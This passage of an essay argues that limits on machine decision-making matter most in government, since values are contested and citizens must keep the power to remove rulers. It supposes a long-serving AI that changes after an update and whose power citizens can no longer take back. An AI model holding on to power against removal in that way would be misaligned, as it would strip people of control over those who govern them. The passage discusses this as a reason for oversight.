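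The case for a fixed limit on what machines may decide is strongest in government. Citizens disagree about what a good budget is, so no record of accuracy can show that a machine has chosen the right one. They also need to be able to remove whoever governs them. A machine that had governed well for 20 years could still change with its next update, and its good record would not help citizens if they could no longer take back its power.
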